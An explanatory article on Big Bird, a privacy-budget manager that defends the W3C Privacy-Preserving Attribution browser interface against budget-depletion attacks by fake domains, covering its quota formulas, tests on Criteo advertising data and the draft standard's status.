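A browser could limit how often a site saves adverts or requests reports, but the number of calls is a poor measure of privacy loss. An honest news site might save 100 adverts, of which only the one that leads to a sale would use any budget. A limit of 20 would block most of them, but it wouldn't stop the attacker's eight domains, because each needs to save only one advert and request one report.

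Limiting how fast sites can spend the budget would stop an attacker from exhausting it in a single visit. With a limit of 2 units a day, however, a site that someone visits daily could still use all 8 units in four days. A limit over a longer period would prevent this, but the attacker could then exhaust that limit instead. A tight limit would also hurt small shops that need to spend their whole budget in a short burst.

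Another option is to limit how much budget can be spent per user action, such as a click. If the limit is 1 unit, the attacker needs eight clicks to drain the budget. Someone playing a game on the attacker's site could easily click that often, so a single popular site could still shut out every honest shop.

Some of these limits would also break the privacy guarantee, which treats each week's adverts as separate data. If the browser caps what one click can spend across several weeks, for example, the budget used by one week's adverts affects whether the browser reports on another week's. Any limit therefore has to work separately for each week.

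### Quotas for adverts and sales

Big Bird, the budget manager that Tholoniat and colleagues designed, is based on how people normally use the web. An honest measurement needs a visit to a site that shows an advert and a later visit to a different site that makes a sale. The attack on the recipe site's visitors produces both from a single visit. Big Bird adds three limits to prevent this:

- Each advertising site has a quota for the budget that reports on its adverts can use.
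- Each purchase site has a quota for the budget that reports on its sales can use, whether the shop or an advertising company requests them.
- Each user action can give only a few domains access to the interface, normally two or three.

The browser also keeps the global budget and a separate budget for each site or company that requests reports. For example, suppose someone sees a shoe advert on a news site and later buys the shoes. The shop and an advertising company each request a report that uses 0.1 of privacy budget. The browser deducts 0.1 from each requester's own budget, and 0.2 from each of the global budget, the news site's quota and the shop's purchase quota.

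The deductions for a report either all succeed or all fail. If any budget or quota is too low, the browser leaves that week's adverts out of the report and deducts nothing for them, so honest sites don't lose budget for data they never receive. The rule also makes attacks harder. If an attacker's request covers adverts on 25 fake sites and one of them has no quota left, the whole request fails and the global budget is unaffected.

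Honest shops can lose data under the same rule. If a buyer saw the shoe advert on two news sites in the same week and one site has exhausted its quota, the shop gets no data from either site for that week. Tholoniat and colleagues think a browser could leave out only the exhausted site, but they have not designed a way to do this without weakening the privacy guarantee.

These limits stop the recipe site's attack in several ways. If each user action can involve two domains, the recipe site and one fake domain can use the interface, but the other seven can't. That fake domain gets no matches, because Big Bird ignores adverts from the same user action. Even without those two rules, an advertising-site quota of 2 would limit the damage to 2 units, because all the adverts are on the recipe site.

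If each purchase site has a quota of 1 unit, an attacker needs at least eight purchase sites to drain all 8 units. At two domains per user action, that takes at least four actions instead of one. The attacker also needs at least four advertising sites if each has a quota of 2, although the same domain can both show adverts and report sales.

A stricter cap of one domain per action would slow the attacker further, but honest links sometimes pass through another site, such as a link shortener. The browser counts domains separately for each week, so the cap does not break the privacy guarantee. Tholoniat and colleagues prove that the privacy loss for each browser and week stays within the global budget, even when sites change their requests based on earlier results.

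### How large the quotas should be

The sizes depend on how much budget honest sites need. Let b be the budget of each site that requests reports. A browser maker then estimates four numbers for a typical browser over one budget period:

- N is the largest number of purchase sites that use any budget.
- M is the largest number of advertising sites whose adverts use any budget.
- n is the largest number of purchase sites that draw on adverts from the same advertising site.
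- r is the extra allowance for advertising companies at each purchase site, as a fraction of b.

The formulas are

purchase-site quota = (1 + r) × b

advertising-site quota = n × (1 + r) × b

global budget = max(N, n × M) × (1 + r) × b.

The global budget equals the total quotas of the expected number of purchase sites or the total quotas of the expected number of advertising sites, whichever is larger.

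The 85th-percentile estimates from the advertising company Criteo's records are N = 4, M = 2 and n = 4. If b is 1 and r is 0, the purchase-site quota is 1, the advertising-site quota is 4 and the global budget is 8, which is the larger of 4 and 4 × 2.

Using the 99th percentile instead would cover nearly all devices but raise the global budget to 32. Even at ε = 8, a result can be up to about 3,000 times as likely with a person's adverts in the data as without them. At ε = 32 the factor is about 79 trillion, which is no meaningful protection. A browser maker must therefore accept either a weak privacy guarantee or some errors for people whose browsing uses a lot of budget.

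### What an attacker needs

Tholoniat and colleagues prove that, on one browser in one week, an attacker can't use more of the global budget than its advertising-site and purchase-site quotas allow. Each user action can open only a few new quotas, so extra fake domains don't help the attacker unless people also visit and click.

The theorem also implies that the damage to a shop's statistics grows at most in proportion to the number of browsers the attacker drains. Suppose a shop counts sales from 10,000 browsers, and each can add at most 1 to the total. An attacker who drains 100 of them can change the total by at most 100.

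So an attacker needs many domains, many user actions and many visitors to do serious damage. But the theorem does not guarantee that the damage will be small, because some attackers may have all three.

### The test on Criteo's data

Criteo released 30 days of records covering 104 million advert views on 220,000 sites, and sales or similar results on 10,000 sites. The release included only a sample of the views, so most devices appeared just once. Tholoniat and colleagues used Criteo's resampling method to build a more realistic dataset of 1.4 million devices. The median device had two advert views and four sales. Device identifiers in the records changed every day, so each budget in the test covered one day instead of a week.

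The researchers then simulated reports for 526 advertisers with at least 100 sales a day. Each advertiser's reports counted sales for five groups, with enough noise to make the counts wrong by about 5%. The researchers also simulated an attacker with 25 fake domains and the traffic of the ten busiest sites. They counted every advert view or sale on those sites as a user action the attacker could exploit.

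The researchers tested two kinds of attacker. A random attacker picks about a third of its domains for each request, without knowing which still have quota. An all-knowing attacker sees the remaining quotas on every device and uses only domains with some left. They compared Big Bird with separate site budgets alone and with a global budget that had no quotas. The table gives the median error in honest advertisers' counts.

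| System | Without an attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Separate site budgets only | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| Global budget without quotas | 5.2% | 48.5% |
| Big Bird, random attacker | 5.2% | 5.5% |
| Big Bird, all-knowing attacker | 5.2% | 28.6% |

Separate budgets are immune to exhaustion attacks because the sites share nothing an attacker could drain, but they provide no global privacy guarantee. With an unprotected global budget, the reported figure for a true count of 1,000 would typically be off by about 485. Big Bird almost eliminates this damage when the attacker is random, though some advertisers fare worse than the median. At the 95th percentile, the error was 14.8% with Big Bird and 87.6% without quotas.

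The all-knowing attacker does much more damage because it never wastes a request on a domain whose quota is used up. Tholoniat and colleagues consider this a worst case that real attackers are unlikely to match. But an attacker that recognises returning visitors could track how much quota its domains have used on each device, and so may come closer to the worst case than the researchers expect.

Popular sites helped the attacker more than extra domains did. For the random attacker, increasing the number of domains from 5 to 100 raised the median error only from 5.2% to 6.4%. The all-knowing attacker reached 29.4% with ten domains and gained nothing from more. When it had the 41st to 50th busiest sites instead of the top ten, the error fell from 29.0% to 10.9%. This is the design's intended result, since attracting visitors usually costs far more than registering domains.

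The data came from only one advertising company. On the open web, several companies could request reports on the same sales, so honest use would leave less of the budget to spare during an attack. A weekly budget would also have to cover more browsing than the daily budgets in the test, and would give attackers more time to use it up.

### Quotas that are too small or too large

A quota that is too small blocks honest reports even when nobody is attacking. An advertising-site quota of 0.5 blocked 16.2% of reports and raised the median error to 14.0%. A quota of 1 blocked only 0.8%, and quotas of 2 or more had almost no effect on honest sites.

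A quota that is too large lets the attacker drain the global budget. With a quota of 4, two of the attacker's advertising sites can use up all 8 units of it, while a quota of 2 means the attacker needs four sites. Under the random attack, the median error was 12.5% with a quota of 3 and levelled off at about 20% for quotas of 5 or more.

The formulas gave a quota of 4, but Tholoniat and colleagues used 2 in their main tests. With a quota of 4, the attack exhausted the global budget often enough to block about 19% of honest reports, compared with less than 1% with a quota of 2. The lower quota did not hurt honest sites, probably because the researchers had deliberately overestimated how much budget those sites needed. A browser maker that simply applied the formulas would have much weaker protection than the headline result of 5.5% suggests. It would need to test smaller quotas on its own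 data and repeat the tests as people's browsing changed.

### Popular sites, single-site attacks and accidental clicks

Big Bird can't do much about an attacker who runs popular sites. A gaming site already has many visitors who click often, so the attacker only needs to register more domains. Tholoniat and colleagues suggest that browsers could require sites to register with a trusted authority before they use the interface. This would limit Sybil domains, but someone would have to run the authority and decide which sites to accept, and small shops might find registration a burden.

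An attacker can also target the quota of a single site. A malicious advertising company that works with a news site could use up the site's quota, and no shop could then measure its adverts there for the rest of the week. This harms only that site and its partners, but Big Bird's guarantee does not cover them. Tholoniat and colleagues suggest dividing a site's quota among its partners, though they leave the details to later work.

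Small quotas make this attack easier. If an advertising site has a quota of 4 and each purchase site can use 1, four purchase sites can exhaust the quota. In the tests, a quota of 2 best protected the global budget, but two purchase sites can exhaust it, which makes each advertising site easier to shut out. Advertising sites can reduce the risk by listing which purchase sites may measure each advert. Under W3C's draft, any purchase site can measure an advert that has no such list.

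The protection also depends on what browsers count as a user action. A dishonest site might place an invisible button over a real one, so that people click it without meaning to. If browsers count such clicks, or treat automatic redirects as new actions, the attacker can open new quotas without deliberate action by visitors.

Under W3C's draft, each user action can switch the interface on for only one new site. If that site redirects the browser to another, the interface switches off until the person acts again. This rule resembles a cap of one domain per action, which kept the median error at or below 10% in the Criteo test even with an all-knowing attacker. It still can't distinguish a deliberate click from one that a site obtained by deception.

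### Where the standard stands

W3C published the first public draft of *Privacy-Preserving Attribution* in April 2025. The trade publication Digiday reported in August 2026 that the proposal had entered a wider review, with input from Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla. According to Tholoniat and colleagues, the standard's editors had considered the risk of depletion attacks an obstacle to that review until they adopted Big Bird's method. The version of 10 September 2026 is still a working draft.

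The September draft includes the global budget, advertising-site quotas and all-or-nothing deductions, but no separate purchase-site quota. Instead, every report on a sale counts against the purchase site's own budget, even if an advertising company requests the report.

This is weaker than Big Bird's quota when a report searches only the current week's adverts, because the draft's formulas then charge the purchase site's budget at most half as much as the global budget. A purchase site with a budget of 1 could therefore use at least 2 units of the global budget. Four fake purchase sites could drain 8 units, whereas an attacker would need eight sites under Big Bird. The attacker would still need enough advertising-site quota and separate user actions.

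The draft also leaves each browser maker to choose the sizes of the budgets and quotas, and the strength of the protection will depend on those choices. Tholoniat and colleagues have added Big Bird to Firefox's prototype of the interface and released their code.

W3C and Tholoniat et al. disagree about which budget should be the main protection. W3C accepts that the assumptions behind separate site budgets don't hold in practice, but still treats those budgets as the primary safeguard. It argues that the global budget has to be so large that it "cannot provide a meaningful DP [differential privacy] protection alone". Tholoniat et al. use site budgets only to manage use, and base their privacy guarantee on the global budget.

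A site budget of 1 would give fairly strong protection if sites had no effect on one another, but they do. A global budget of 8 limits privacy loss even when sites affect one another, but it still permits a large loss in the worst case. Keeping both is sensible, as long as browser makers don't present the site budget as a proven limit.

Google's earlier browser-based system for measuring adverts, which Digiday says was mainly for Chrome, had a similar gap. Tholoniat and colleagues point out that it supported several advertising companies but its privacy proof covered only one at a time.

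Critics also object to W3C's decision process, which they told Digiday favours large technology companies because taking part requires so many hours of work. W3C overruled formal objections to the working group's charter, including complaints about conflicts of interest. Two of the Big Bird researchers, who work at Meta and Mozilla, are also editors of the standard. This probably helped W3C adopt the defence quickly, but it also means that some of the defence's designers helped decide whether to adopt it.
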